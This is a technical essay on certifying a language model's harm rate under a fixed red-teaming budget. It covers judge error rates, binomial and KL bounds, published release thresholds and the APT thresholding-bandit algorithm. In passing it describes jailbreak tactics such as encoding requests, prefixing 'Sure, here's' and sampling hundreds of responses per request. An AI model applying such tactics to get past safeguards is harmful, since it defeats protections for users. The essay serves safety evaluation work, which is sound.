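# Thresholding bandits for red-teaming: certifying a model's harm rate on a fixed attack budget

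## Harm rates, release thresholds and attack budgets

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking an AI model to learn whether it will produce output that its developer wants to prevent, such as instructions for making a weapon. People write some of the attack prompts, and programs generate others by the thousand. Red teams traditionally looked for examples of unwanted output. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe this use as a kind of existence proof, in which one bad output shows that a weakness exists and nobody tries to count how often attacks work. Increasingly, though, developers and researchers report the share of attacks that worked as an "attack success rate".

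Counting harmful outputs lets a developer set a standard in advance, such as fewer than one harmful output per hundred attacks, and hold a model back until tests show that it meets the standard. Each test attack takes time and money, so the tester can run only a limited number and must decide which kinds to run. Thresholding bandits, a branch of sequential statistics, are methods for making that decision. They choose which option to sample next, one at a time, to sort the options into those above and those below a threshold. In red-teaming, the goal is a certificate that the harm rate is below the threshold, issued by a procedure whose chance of passing a model that doesn't meet the standard has a limit known in advance.

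### How an attempt becomes a 0 or a 1

An attempt is one test attack on the model, usually starting from a harmful request. The tester may send the request as it stands or disguise it, for instance by encoding it or adding an instruction to begin the answer with "Sure, here's". A judge then compares the model's response with a definition of harm and records 1 for harmful or 0 for not harmful. The judge can be a person, a program that searches for set phrases, or another language model. Testers group attempts into categories, which are defined classes of attack from which they can draw new attempts. The harm rate of a category, written μ, is the probability that an attempt drawn from it produces a harmful response.

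Judges make mistakes, and when harm is rare the mistakes can swamp the thing being measured. As Chouldechova and colleagues show, the rate that a tester should expect to see is

expected measured rate = TPR × μ + FPR × (1 − μ),

where TPR is the share of harmful outputs that the judge catches and FPR is the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly flags. Take a true harm rate of 0.2% and a judge that catches 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The measured rate comes out near 1.2%, almost all of it false alarms, and a good model fails a 1% standard. The opposite fault is more dangerous. A judge that never raises a false alarm but misses half of the harmful outputs turns a true rate of 1.6% into a measured 0.8%. Nor can a tester measure a judge's errors once and reuse the figures for the next model: Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier jailbreaking study whose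 judges often mistook one safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for harm, a mistake they rarely made on other models.

Test prompts can also be unsuitable for measuring harm. In a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts, the same researchers found questions about how adult websites run their paid subscriptions, which a model can answer without violating any sensible reading of a usage policy. They judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the set's ten prompts about political activities.

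### A harm rate needs an attack procedure

A harm rate belongs to a model, an attack procedure and a scoring rule taken together, not to the model alone. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that an observed rate depends on the model, the procedure for eliciting harm, the scoring rule, the threat model (who is attacking, and with what means) and the sampling protocol, and that changing any of the last four changes the rate even if the model stays the same.

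The number of responses an attack draws per request can greatly change its measured success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an older open model from Meta, in which one attack scored 89% and the other 31%. The higher-scoring attack drew 392 responses to each request and counted a success if the most promising one was harmful, while the other drew a single response. If each response to a request independently has a 1% chance of being harmful, the probability of at least one harmful response in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. The same model can therefore have a harm rate of 1% per response and 98% per request.

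Published figures often leave the unit of counting unclear. Kaur discusses the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports that the model gave a response worse than a fixed refusal on four of 328 held-out prompts, or 1.2%. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not give the number of bad responses. If one bad response was enough to count a prompt, the rate per response could be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%, so it could be above or below a 1% threshold. From here on, an attempt means one attack drawn from a category, one response and one score.

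Some testers directly measure how much a model's results depend on the attack. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes benchmarks, grades a model on ordinary harmful prompts and again after applying publicly known jailbreaks. It uses the same automated judges both times and reports the difference between the two grades as a "Resilience Gap".

### Three claims about safety

A developer who has run many attacks might want to make any of these claims:

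- The average harm rate over a stated mix of attacks is below the threshold.
- Every listed category has a harm rate below the threshold.
- No successful attack exists.

An average harm rate can hide a bad category. Suppose nine categories have a harm rate of 0.1% and one has a rate of 5%. In an equal mix the average is 0.59%, which is under 1%, but an attacker who uses only the bad category succeeds one time in twenty. The average also depends on the mix. If the bad category makes up 30% of the attacks, the average rises to 1.57% even though the model hasn't changed. An average is appropriate when the mix is known and stable, as it might be for ordinary traffic. Attackers choose their own mix, so requiring every category to pass is more useful against them, because it guarantees that the average will pass for any mix of those categories.

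That standard also has a weakness, because the result depends on where somebody draws the category boundaries. A category with a harm rate of 0.8% may contain a family of attacks that makes up a tenth of it and works 8% of the time. That family would fail the standard if it were listed separately. The claim covers only the listed categories, sampled in the stated way, and not the subgroups within them.

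Counting harmful outputs can test the average and the category rates, but it cannot establish that no successful attack exists. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, reported in its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that none of its attacks broke the safeguards of two leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, and that its testers found no universal jailbreak for either up to an estimated cost of $14,000 to the attacker. Some other attack might still work. Kaur explains that a model that very rarely produces the harmful output will almost always look clean in testing, just as a model incapable of producing it would, so a clean result hardly changes the odds between the two. A single reproduced harmful output changes them a great deal. It does not, however, refute a claim that the harm rate is below 1%, because that standard allows for some harmful outputs.

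### Bandits, budgets and exams

The word "bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", a nickname for the slot machine. A gambler faces a row of machines with unknown chances of paying out and decides after each play which machine to try next. Each machine is called an arm and each play a pull. In the best-known version of the problem, the gambler wants to win as much as possible while learning which machine is best. In "pure exploration", the gambler is judged only on the conclusion reached at the end, not on the winnings along the way. Certification is a pure exploration problem in which each category is an arm, each attempt is a pull, and a harmful output during testing counts only as information.

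Locatelli, Gutzeit and Carpentier (2016), in *An optimal algorithm for the Thresholding Bandit Problem*, study how to sort K arms with unknown means μ₁ to μ_K around a fixed threshold τ. The learner chooses each arm based on the results so far, which is called adaptive sampling. After T pulls, it names the arms whose means it judges to be at or above τ. They compare this problem to an exam, in which everyone above the pass mark passes, and contrast it with a contest, in which only the best few win. A release decision is like an exam because it does not matter which category is worst if all of them are below the release threshold. A category is hard to sort when its gap, Δ = |μ − τ|, is small, because its results then look much like those of a category on the other side of the threshold.

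Researchers study the problem in two settings. With a fixed budget, the learner has T pulls and tries to minimize the probability of a mistake. With fixed confidence, the learner is allowed a set probability of error and tries to use as few pulls as possible. Locatelli and colleagues stress that the settings are very different in general and that results do not carry over from one to the other. A developer preparing a release has both a budget that cannot grow and an error limit that should not be relaxed. If the attempts run out before the evidence is strong enough, it is sensible to leave the question unresolved. The possible verdicts are therefore pass, fail and unresolved.

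### Two errors with unequal costs

Locatelli and colleagues define the problem so that wrongly placing an arm above the threshold counts as much as wrongly placing one below it. In release decisions, the two errors have different consequences. A false release means passing a model when at least one category is at or above the threshold. Wrongly holding back a model that meets the standard mostly causes delay.

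Kaur turns the difference in cost into a required strength of evidence. Let L be the cost of releasing an unacceptable model divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay, and let O be the odds, before testing, that the model is unacceptable. Let Λ be the likelihood ratio, the probability of the observed results if the model is unacceptable divided by their probability if it is acceptable. After testing, the odds are O × Λ. Releasing has the lower expected cost when those odds are at most 1/L, and therefore when

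Λ ≤ 1 / (L × O).

If a false release is 100 times as bad as a delay, and the model is equally likely to be acceptable or unacceptable before testing, release is justified only when the results are at least 100 times as probable under an acceptable model as under an unacceptable one. If earlier evidence had put the odds of an unacceptable model at one to nine, a factor of about 11 would be enough. Kaur calculates that a run with no harmful outputs reaches the factor of 100 after 915 attempts if the unacceptable rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is 0.5%, and after 92,097 attempts if the rates are 0.01% and 0.005%.

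Developers and statisticians more often state a limit on the error itself, such as "at most a 5% chance of false release". This means that if the model fails the standard, the procedure will pass it at most one time in twenty. It does not mean that at most 5% of released models are bad, since that share also depends on how many bad models are tested. Suppose the procedure passes unacceptable models 5% of the time and acceptable ones 80% of the time. A pass is then 16 times as probable for an acceptable model. If the model was equally likely to be acceptable or unacceptable before testing, a pass justifies release only if a false release is at most 16 times as bad as a delay. A developer who accepts the 100-to-1 ratio would need a limit of 0.8%, or good reason before testing to think the chance that the model is unacceptable is below about 14%. The 5% limit is a convention and looks too loose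 for catastrophic harms.

### Published release thresholds

Very few published documents give a numerical threshold for release. The clearest case from a developer was xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries on an internal biology and chemistry benchmark before it could be deployed. It also required a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

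AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* criticized xAI for not saying whether the same 1-in-20 figure, in an earlier policy, applied with or without jailbreaks. The objection is fair, because a limit on a rate means little until the attack procedure is fixed. xAI does test its models both with and without jailbreaks. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports response rates to harmful queries, and the company also tests whether jailbreak templates make the model answer requests it would otherwise have refused. But xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in effect since 30 June, no longer contains either numerical condition and bases the final decision on "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence".

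Other developers' thresholds mostly concern a model's capabilities. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve companies' policies by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists capability thresholds among the shared components. These are levels of ability at which a model could pose severe risk and would need new protections. They determine when safeguards are necessary, but not how often an attack may get through them. Anthropic's report on its ASL-3 safeguards states the deployment standard in words, requiring "significant obstacles" on the most likely paths by which AI could help someone obtain and use weapons of mass destruction.

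European rules leave the figure to the companies as well. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code of practice that providers of general-purpose AI can use to comply with the EU's AI Act. Under it, developers of the most advanced models should define measurable risk tiers and add a safety margin to allow for faults such as tests that fail to draw out what a model can do. They may proceed only if they find the risks acceptable, and the measure on acceptance criteria sets no numerical rate. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that providers choose their own level of acceptable risk but have to fix it beforehand, so that they cannot loosen it as a release approaches. The threshold for a statistical guarantee must also be fixed in advance, because a developer who has seen the results can always pick one that the model passes.

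The strictest public threshold comes from MLCommons' AILuminate safety benchmark, which awards its top grade, "Excellent", to systems with under 0.1% violating responses. The lower grades are relative to a reference system built from two small open models. "Good", for example, means between half and one and a half times as many violations as that system. The grades do not bind anyone to withhold a model. The test covers 12 hazard categories and uses 12,000 private prompts. If those were divided evenly, each category would have 1,000, and a single violation would be enough to miss the top grade in that category. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists version 1.0 results for 15 systems, most from 2024, and none earned "Excellent". MLCommons warns of substantial uncertainty from the choice of prompts, errors by the automated judges and variation between responses.

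Even developers who publish results rarely give enough detail for an outsider to apply a threshold. In nine public disclosures about frontier models, Kaur found only one measured harm rate reported with exact counts of both harmful results and trials.

### Ten categories and 20,000 attempts

A single numerical example makes the methods easier to compare. A developer has listed ten attack categories and will release a model only if each has a harm rate below τ = 1%, a figure between MLCommons' 0.1% and xAI's former 5%. The budget is T = 20,000 attempts. The probability of a false release must be at most 5%, whatever the true harm rates are. The example initially assumes that attempts are independent, harm rates stay constant during testing, and the judge makes no errors.

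Nine categories have a harm rate of 0.2% and one has a rate of 0.8%, so the model should pass, but the tester doesn't know these rates. The table shows the expected results of an even split of 2,000 attempts per category, with a category exactly at the threshold for comparison.

| Category | Harm rate (μ) | Gap (Δ) | Expected harmful outputs in 2,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of nine | 0.2% | 0.8 points | 4 |
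| The tenth | 0.8% | 0.2 points | 16 |
| At the threshold (not in the model) | 1.0% | 0 | 20 |

In total, the tester can expect about 52 harmful outputs. Each is a working attack on a model that meets its standard, so the tester cannot claim that no attack exists. The nine easy categories are clearly distinguishable from failing ones, but the tenth is not. A category with a harm rate of exactly 1%, which fails the standard, would produce 16 or fewer harmful outputs in about 22% of such tests, far more often than a 5% limit on false release allows.

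## What a fixed number of attempts shows about one attack category

Sixteen harmful outputs in 2,000 attempts are too many to pass a category at a 1% threshold. A tester can find the largest passing count with the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count when attempts are independent and share one harm rate.

### Clean runs

The simplest test passes a category only if all n attempts are harmless. A single attempt is harmless with probability 1 − μ, so a clean run has probability (1 − μ)ⁿ. Among categories that fail the standard, one exactly at the threshold has the best chance of passing. Holding that chance to 5% requires (1 − τ)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or

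n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − τ).

A threshold of 1% needs 299 clean attempts, and a threshold of 0.1% needs 2,995.

The same calculation gives an upper bound on the harm rate after a clean run. After n clean attempts, the 95% upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three. After 2,000 clean attempts, the bound is 0.15%.

The 95% means that the method gives too low a bound at most one time in twenty, not that this particular category has a 95% probability of lying below its bound. *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Longjohn, Wu and colleagues, 2025) computes probabilities of the second kind for refusals and other yes/no scores. It represents beliefs about the rate before testing (the prior) as a beta distribution, then adds the observed counts to the distribution's two parameters. If all rates are equally plausible beforehand, 298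 clean attempts leave a 5% probability that the rate is 1% or more, which is almost the same answer as before. But a developer whose prior is worth another 98 clean attempts reaches that 5% after only 200, and a category exactly at the threshold has a 13% chance of producing no harmful responses in 200 attempts. A favourable prior therefore cannot be used to guarantee a limit on false releases that holds whatever the true rates are.

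### Allowing some harmful outputs

A clean-run test needs few attempts, but it rejects many categories with acceptable harm rates. A category with a harm rate of 0.2% has only a 55% chance of producing no harmful output in 299 attempts.

The Clopper-Pearson interval extends the bound to any count. Suppose k of n attempts produce harmful outputs. The 95% upper limit is the harm rate at which k or fewer harmful outputs would occur exactly 5% of the time, and the category passes if this limit is below τ. The 95% lower limit is the rate at which k or more would occur exactly 5% of the time. A two-sided 95% interval uses 2.5% instead of 5% for each limit. For the four bad prompts out of 328 in the Claude 2 model card, Kaur gives an interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. Because the interval includes 1%, that result could neither pass nor fail a 1% standard.

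Only the upper limit matters for certification. For several numbers of attempts, the table shows the largest count that passes at a 1% threshold and the chance that each kind of category in the running example passes.

| Attempts | Harmful outputs allowed | Chance of passing at 0.2% | Chance of passing at 0.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 55% | 9% |
| 473 | 1 | 76% | 11% |
| 628 | 2 | 87% | 12% |
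| 1,049 | 5 | 98% | 16% |
| 2,000 | 12 | over 99.9% | 19% |

The tester has to choose a row before starting. Every row limits false release to 5%, and rows with more attempts give a good category a better chance of passing. That chance rises quickly for the 0.2% category, but the 0.8% category would need roughly 14,000 attempts to have an 80% chance of passing, which is most of the budget for all ten categories.

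### Why the gap alone does not set the cost

The Kullback-Leibler divergence explains the difference in cost. For yes/no outcomes with true rate p and comparison rate q, it is

KL(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

KL(p, q) measures how much evidence an average attempt provides that the true rate is p rather than q. With p = 0.2% and q = 1%, a harmless output is slightly more probable at the lower rate, so it adds 0.008 to the log-likelihood ratio in favour of 0.2%. A harmful output is five times as probable at the higher rate, so it subtracts 1.61, cancelling about 200 harmless ones. If the true rate is 0.2%, the average gain per attempt is KL(0.2%, 1%) = 0.0048, so raising the log-likelihood ratio by 1 takes about 208 attempts on average.

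The Chernoff bound links KL divergence to error probabilities. If the true rate is τ, the probability that the observed share of harmful outputs is p or lower is at most e^(−n × KL(p, τ)). Setting this bound to 5% gives n = 3.0/KL(p, τ), or about 623 attempts for an observed share of 0.2%. With p = 0, the formula gives 299 attempts, the same number as the clean-run test.

The divergence also sets a minimum average number of attempts for any test. A test with a 5% limit on false release and an 80% chance of passing a category with a 0.2% harm rate must use at least 396 attempts on average. If the harm rate is 0.8%, the minimum is about 8,800.

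Many bandit guarantees use a cruder measure of difficulty, the inverse square of the gap.

| True harm rate | Gap to 1% | 1/KL | 1/Δ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.8 points | 208 | 15,625 |
| 0.8% | 0.2 points | 4,611 | 250,000 |

The cruder rule, from Hoeffding's inequality, replaces KL(p, τ) with 2Δ². It is valid but loose at low harm rates, because it must also hold near 50%, where results vary most. The variance of one attempt is μ(1 − μ), which is 0.25 at a harm rate of 50% and 0.0099 at 1%. With an observed share of 0.2%, a tester using Hoeffding's inequality would need 23,405 attempts to pass the category, more than the entire budget of 20,000, while the KL rule needs about 623.

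### The lowest rate a benchmark can certify

Kaur applies the arithmetic of clean runs to published safety benchmarks, asking how strongly a clean result favours an acceptable model over an unacceptable one. Kaur's symbol τ stands for the required likelihood ratio, not for a release threshold. Here F is the factor by which a result must favour the acceptable model, so Kaur's τ is 1/F. Let p be the unacceptable harm rate and r × p the acceptable one. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is

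Λ = [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]ⁿ,

and reaching the factor F takes approximately

n = ln F / (p(1 − r)).

Kaur mostly sets r to one half, the improvement that safety reports most often claim. A clean run is weaker evidence of a halved harm rate when the harm is rarer. On AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, a clean run favours a 0.5% rate over a 1% rate by a factor of nearly 14, but favours 0.05% over 0.1% by a factor of only 1.3.

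This standard is stricter than a 5% limit on false release. A run of 299 clean attempts satisfies that limit, but it is only 4.5 times as likely at a 0.5% harm rate as at a 1% rate, because a model at 0.5% would produce such a run just 22% of the time. Reaching a factor of 10 takes 458 clean attempts.

Solving the formula for p gives the lowest unacceptable rate that a benchmark of at most N attempts can rule out with strength F:

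lowest rate ≈ ln F / (N(1 − r)).

Kaur takes 100,000 attempts as the feasible maximum. With F = 2 and r = ½, the boundary is then 0.0014%. For a category below this boundary, a clean benchmark of up to 100,000 attempts cannot even double the odds in favour of the acceptable model, however varied its prompts. With 2,000 attempts and F = 100, the boundary rises to about 0.46%. The result assumes a fixed scoring rule. A rule that also counts borderline answers raises the harm rate and can move a category above the boundary.

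Whether one harmful output should outweigh an otherwise clean record depends on the harm rates being compared. In 520 prompts, a single harmful output is about 7 times as likely at a rate of 0.5% as at 1%, because a 1% model would be expected to produce five. But it is 1.54 times as likely at 0.1% as at 0.05%. That is stronger evidence than a clean run, which favours the lower rate by a factor of 1.3. Kaur calculates that, for 520 prompts, the two results are equally strong evidence when the unacceptable rate is 0.133%.

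Kaur's audit of eight evaluation suites focuses on their size. The next table covers five of the suites and the 100,000-attempt ceiling. It gives the chance that a model with the stated harm rate produces no harmful output, which Kaur calls the false-certification probability.

| Suite | Attempts | 1% rate | 0.1% rate | 0.01% rate | 0.001% rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 8.1% | 77.9% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
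| StrongREJECT | 313 | 4.3% | 73.1% | 96.9% | 99.7% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 1.8% | 67.0% | 96.1% | 99.6% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.5% | 59.4% | 94.9% | 99.5% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | under 0.1% | 12.2% | 81.1% | 97.9% |
| Feasibility ceiling | 100,000 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 36.8% |

Seven of the eight suites are large enough to keep the chance of falsely certifying a 1% harm rate below 5%, but none is large enough to do so for a 0.1% rate. Kaur describes the shortfall for rare categories as three orders of magnitude. That is about right for AdvBench at a rate of 0.001%, which would require 576 times as many prompts, but at 0.01% it would need only 58 times as many. Comparing two models takes more prompts than bounding one model's harm rate. If one model's rate is 1% and another's is 0.5%, AdvBench has only a 22.6% chance of detecting the difference, and raising that chance to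 80% would take about 3,679 prompts per model.

Kaur acknowledges that these figures are little guide to the quality of the suites, because the calculation uses only each suite's number of prompts and assumed harm rates. XSTest's 250 safe prompts measure whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test, so a clean run on either doesn't mean the model withstood attacks. Kaur also concedes that the mathematics is elementary and rests on a result from 1983. The independence assumption overstates the evidence from the suites, since prompts built from shared templates provide less information than the same number of independent prompts. A clean run also covers only attacks like those in the test.

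Kaur names one finding that would move the boundary, a way of eliciting harm in which the number of attempts needed grows more slowly than 1/p as harm becomes rarer. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tries something close to this. Because 2,000 responses from a model typically contain no failure, counting failures gives no usable estimate of the rate. The method instead makes failures more common, measures their rate under those conditions, and works back to the rate in the original model. The estimate is only as good as that extrapolation, so a certificate would need a limit on the extrapolation's error. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by steering the model towards harmful outputs in a way that keeps the bounds rigorous. However, it improves the lower bound, which plain sampling usually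 leaves at zero, and a higher lower bound can show that a model fails a standard but not that it passes.

### Errors in scoring

All of these counts assume that the judge's scores are correct. Let m be the judge's miss rate (1 − TPR in the earlier formula) and f its false-alarm rate (FPR).

Certification takes more attempts when the judge misses harmful outputs. If a judge misses half of them and raises no false alarms, it flags 0.5% of attempts in a category whose true harm rate is at the 1% threshold. Ruling out a harm rate that high then takes 598 attempts with no flags instead of 299. A tester who didn't know about the misses and stopped at 299 would pass such a category 22% of the time.

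False alarms can make certification impossible. With f = 1% and no correction, even a model that never produces harm looks like one exactly at the threshold, and it passes at most 5% of the time however many attempts the tester runs. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) reports the same problem outside red-teaming, at the educational company MagicSchool, which runs 21 automated evaluators. Once real failures became rare there, a false-alarm rate as low as 1% swamped them.

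Recent measurements of automated judges on harmful outputs find error rates well above what a 1% threshold allows. The most useful come from *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which compared FAR.AI's automated judge with human labels on 600 attempted jailbreaks. The judge combines three scores from GPT-5.4-mini, for compliance, relevance and harmful content, and flags a response only if all three are high enough. It wrongly flagged 8 of 354 harmless responses (2.3%) and missed 58 of 246 harmful ones (23.6%). Errors varied by subject, with the judge missing a third of harmful biology responses but 11% of those on cyberattacks. It wrongly flagged 7.6% of harmless chemistry responses and less than 3% in every other subject. These error rates are good enough for FAR.AI's purpose because the leaderboard looks for jailbreaks that work more than 75% of the time.

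Even these figures may make the judge look more accurate than it is. When its label differed from the first human label, reviewers relabelled the response without seeing either one, and they overturned 18 of the 84 human labels. They did not recheck responses where the two labels had agreed, so any shared mistakes remain.

Other judges do worse. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested four on 596 human-labelled responses. A classifier trained for the task caught 97.4% of harmful responses, but Gao's figures imply that it also flagged about 16% of harmless ones. Three general-purpose models prompted to act as judges caught between 6% and 65% of harmful responses, though all three were small open models, and Gao acknowledges that the wording of the prompts may explain part of the result.

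*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges performed close to chance on responses to attacks. Human raters labelled 6,642 responses that an automated judge had flagged, and the paper counts 5,205 of them as harmless (the percentages printed beside the counts appear to be reversed). Because the raters saw only flagged responses, the study provides evidence about false alarms but not about how much harm that judge missed. It also weakens the case for using several judges, since on some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

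### Correcting for the judge

If m and f are known, a tester can work back from the share of flagged attempts to the harm rate:

estimated harm rate = (flagged share − f) / (1 − m − f).

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, devised in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form for failure rates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimator becomes unstable when the denominator is small, which happens when the judge is not much better than guessing.

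The numerator is also unreliable when harms are rare. If FAR.AI's judge flags 2.5% of attempts and f is at its measured 2.3%, the estimated harm rate is about 0.3%. But the 95% interval for f runs from 1.1% to 4.4%, and the estimate is about 1.9% at the lower end and negative at the upper end.

Gao recommends the simpler correction of multiplying the flagged share by the judge's precision, the proportion of flagged responses that are truly harmful. But precision falls as harm becomes rarer. About 45% of Gao's responses were harmful, and the judge's precision was 83.5%. At a harm rate of 1%, its precision would be about 6%.

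A certificate has to allow for uncertainty in m and f. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, build a confidence interval that covers both the test results and the human-labelled sample used to measure the judge. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, address certification directly. They convert the release threshold into the share of attempts that the judge would flag at that threshold,

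τ′ = f + (1 − m − f)τ,

and pass the model only if the flagged share is below

τ′ − 1.645 × √[τ′(1 − τ′)/n + τ²m(1 − m)/n₁ + (1 − τ)²f(1 − f)/n₀],

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of harmful and harmless responses in the human-labelled sample, and 1.645 corresponds to a 5% error limit.

With FAR.AI's error rates and 2,000 attempts, τ′ is 3.0% and the cut-off is 1.6%. A model that never produced harm would have about 2.3% of its responses flagged, so it would usually fail. More attempts would barely help, because the cut-off approaches only 1.7% as their number grows. The obstacle is that f was measured on only 354 harmless responses. Even with unlimited attempts, f would have to be measured on more than 1,000 harmless responses to give a harmless model an even chance of passing.

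At a 1% threshold, the formula gives the uncertainty in f a weight of 0.98 and the uncertainty in m a weight of 0.0001, so nearly all the labelling effort should go to harmless responses. Lee and colleagues propose using a small pilot sample to set this balance.

Feng and colleagues' method has not been properly tested at thresholds this low. Their main simulation uses a 25% threshold, and they acknowledge that their normal approximation may be imprecise for rare failures, where they suggest Clopper-Pearson bounds. They also derive a condition under which the judge is more useful than the human-labelled sample alone. For a category with a harm rate of 0.2% and a 1% threshold, that condition requires a false-alarm rate below about 0.2%, even if the judge detects every failure. None of FAR.AI's measurements is precise enough to establish a rate that low.

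Having people check every flagged response is more practical. At a false-alarm rate of 2.3%, the full budget of 20,000 attempts would produce about 450 false alarms, which is few enough to read. If the reviewers are accurate, the false-alarm rate f falls to zero and only misses remain. The tester can then use half of the 5% error limit to bound the miss rate m and the other half for the test itself. With FAR.AI's upper limit of 29.3% for m, the tester needs about 520 clean attempts instead of 299.

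The result then depends on the judge's miss rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automated judges for customer transaction agents, concludes that a near-zero flag rate gives no information about the true rate when the judge catches only about a fifth of defects. This is correct when nobody has measured the miss rate on the kind of output in question. But it is too strong if the judge is known to catch a fifth, because 1,497 attempts without a flag would then exclude a 1% true rate.

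Developers of robust models are likely to be in that position. In FAR.AI's sample, all 246 harmful responses came from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, and none of the 200 responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were harmful. A robust model produces little harmful output to test a judge on, so its developer has to use a miss rate measured on weaker models, even though a judge's errors can differ between models.

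## Dividing attempts among categories: the thresholding bandit

A tester with reliable scores still has to decide how many attempts each category should get. In the running example, an even split gives the nine 0.2% categories more than they need and the 0.8% category far too few. The tester doesn't know in advance which category is hard, so they have to adjust the split as results come in.

### The problem and its complexity

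Locatelli and colleagues add a tolerance ε, which may be zero, to the task of sorting K arms around a threshold τ with T pulls. The loss is 1 if the algorithm places any arm with a mean of at least τ + ε below the threshold, or any arm with a mean under τ − ε above it, and 0 otherwise. The loss is the same for one such mistake as for ten, and misplacing an arm inside the tolerance band does not add to it. The expected loss is therefore the probability of misplacing at least one arm outside the band.

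Locatelli and colleagues combine the gaps into a single measure of a problem's difficulty, the complexity

H = Σ (|μᵢ − τ| + ε)⁻²,

where the sum runs over all the arms. With ε = 0, each of the nine easy categories in the running example contributes 1/0.008² = 15,625, and the tenth contributes 1/0.002² = 250,000. The total is H = 390,625, of which the tenth category accounts for 64%.

### How APT chooses the next attempt

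Their algorithm, APT (Anytime Parameter-free Thresholding), works as follows:

1. Pull each arm once.
2. For each arm i, compute the observed mean μ̂ᵢ of its Tᵢ pulls so far.
3. Estimate its gap as Δ̂ᵢ = |μ̂ᵢ − τ| + ε.
4. Compute the index Bᵢ = √Tᵢ × Δ̂ᵢ.
5. Pull the arm with the smallest index, and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.
6. Report every arm with an observed mean of at least τ as above the threshold, and the rest as below.

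The error in an observed mean shrinks in proportion to 1/√Tᵢ, so the index measures the estimated gap relative to its likely error. A small index means the evidence about an arm is weak, either because the arm has had few pulls or because its mean seems close to the threshold. Pulling an arm usually raises its index until another arm has the lowest, so the indices level out over time.

By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that arm i's observed mean lies on the wrong side of the threshold after a fixed number of pulls Tᵢ is at most e^(−2TᵢΔᵢ²). Equal indices make TᵢΔᵢ², and therefore this bound, the same for every arm. The ideal number of pulls for arm i is then T/(HΔᵢ²). In the running example, that is 12,800 attempts for the 0.8% category and 800 for each of the others. All ten indices equal about 0.226, since √12,800 × 0.002 = √800 × 0.008.

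If the tester places a category below the threshold whenever its observed rate is under 1%, an even split of 2,000 attempts per category gives a 19% chance of at least one mistake, by binomial calculation. Almost all of that chance comes from the tenth category. Giving the tenth category 12,800 attempts and each of the others 800 reduces the chance to about 1%.

APT has to find this split without knowing the gaps. It also doesn't need to know H or the budget in advance, so a tester can stop it at any time. Locatelli and colleagues compared it with other methods in 5,000 simulated runs on ten yes/no arms, with a budget of 500 pulls, a threshold of 50% and a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Only a method tuned with the true value of H did better, and with poor tuning that method did about as badly as even sampling. Because the threshold was 50%, these results are weak evidence about harm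 rates near 1%.

### Upper and lower bounds on the error

The theory assumes that each arm's results are R-sub-Gaussian, which means roughly that extreme values are no more likely than under a normal distribution with standard deviation R. Any quantity between 0 and 1 satisfies this with R = ½. APT's probability of a mistake is then at most

exp(−T/(64R²H) + 2 ln((ln T + 1)K)).

The proof starts from the event that every arm's running average stays close to its true mean throughout the run, with a permitted error that shrinks as the arm gets more pulls. The bound comes from the probability that this event fails. When the event holds, at least one arm must have received its ideal share of the pulls, because the shares add up to the whole budget. The last time APT pulled that arm, its index was the smallest, which is possible only if every other arm had already received at least an eighth of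 its own ideal share. With that many pulls, each observed mean is within half a gap of the true mean and therefore on the correct side of the threshold.

The lower bound applies to every possible algorithm. Locatelli and colleagues consider normally distributed arms with variance 1 and tell the learner every gap, leaving only the direction unknown. In one problem, all the arms are above the threshold. In each of K others, one arm is the same distance below it instead. Some arm must receive no more than its ideal share of pulls, T/(HΔᵢ²), and the evidence for distinguishing its two possible positions is then limited to a multiple of T/H. An algorithm that usually gets the all-above problem right must therefore sometimes miss the arm that has moved. On at least one of the problems, the probability of a mistake is at least

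exp(−3T/H − 4 ln(12(ln T + 1)K)).

Both exponents contain T/H, so APT is optimal in the sense that no algorithm can improve on its dependence on the budget and the gaps by more than a constant factor. For R = 1, the two constants are 3 and 1/64, so the bounds do not rule out an algorithm that needs up to 192 times fewer pulls.

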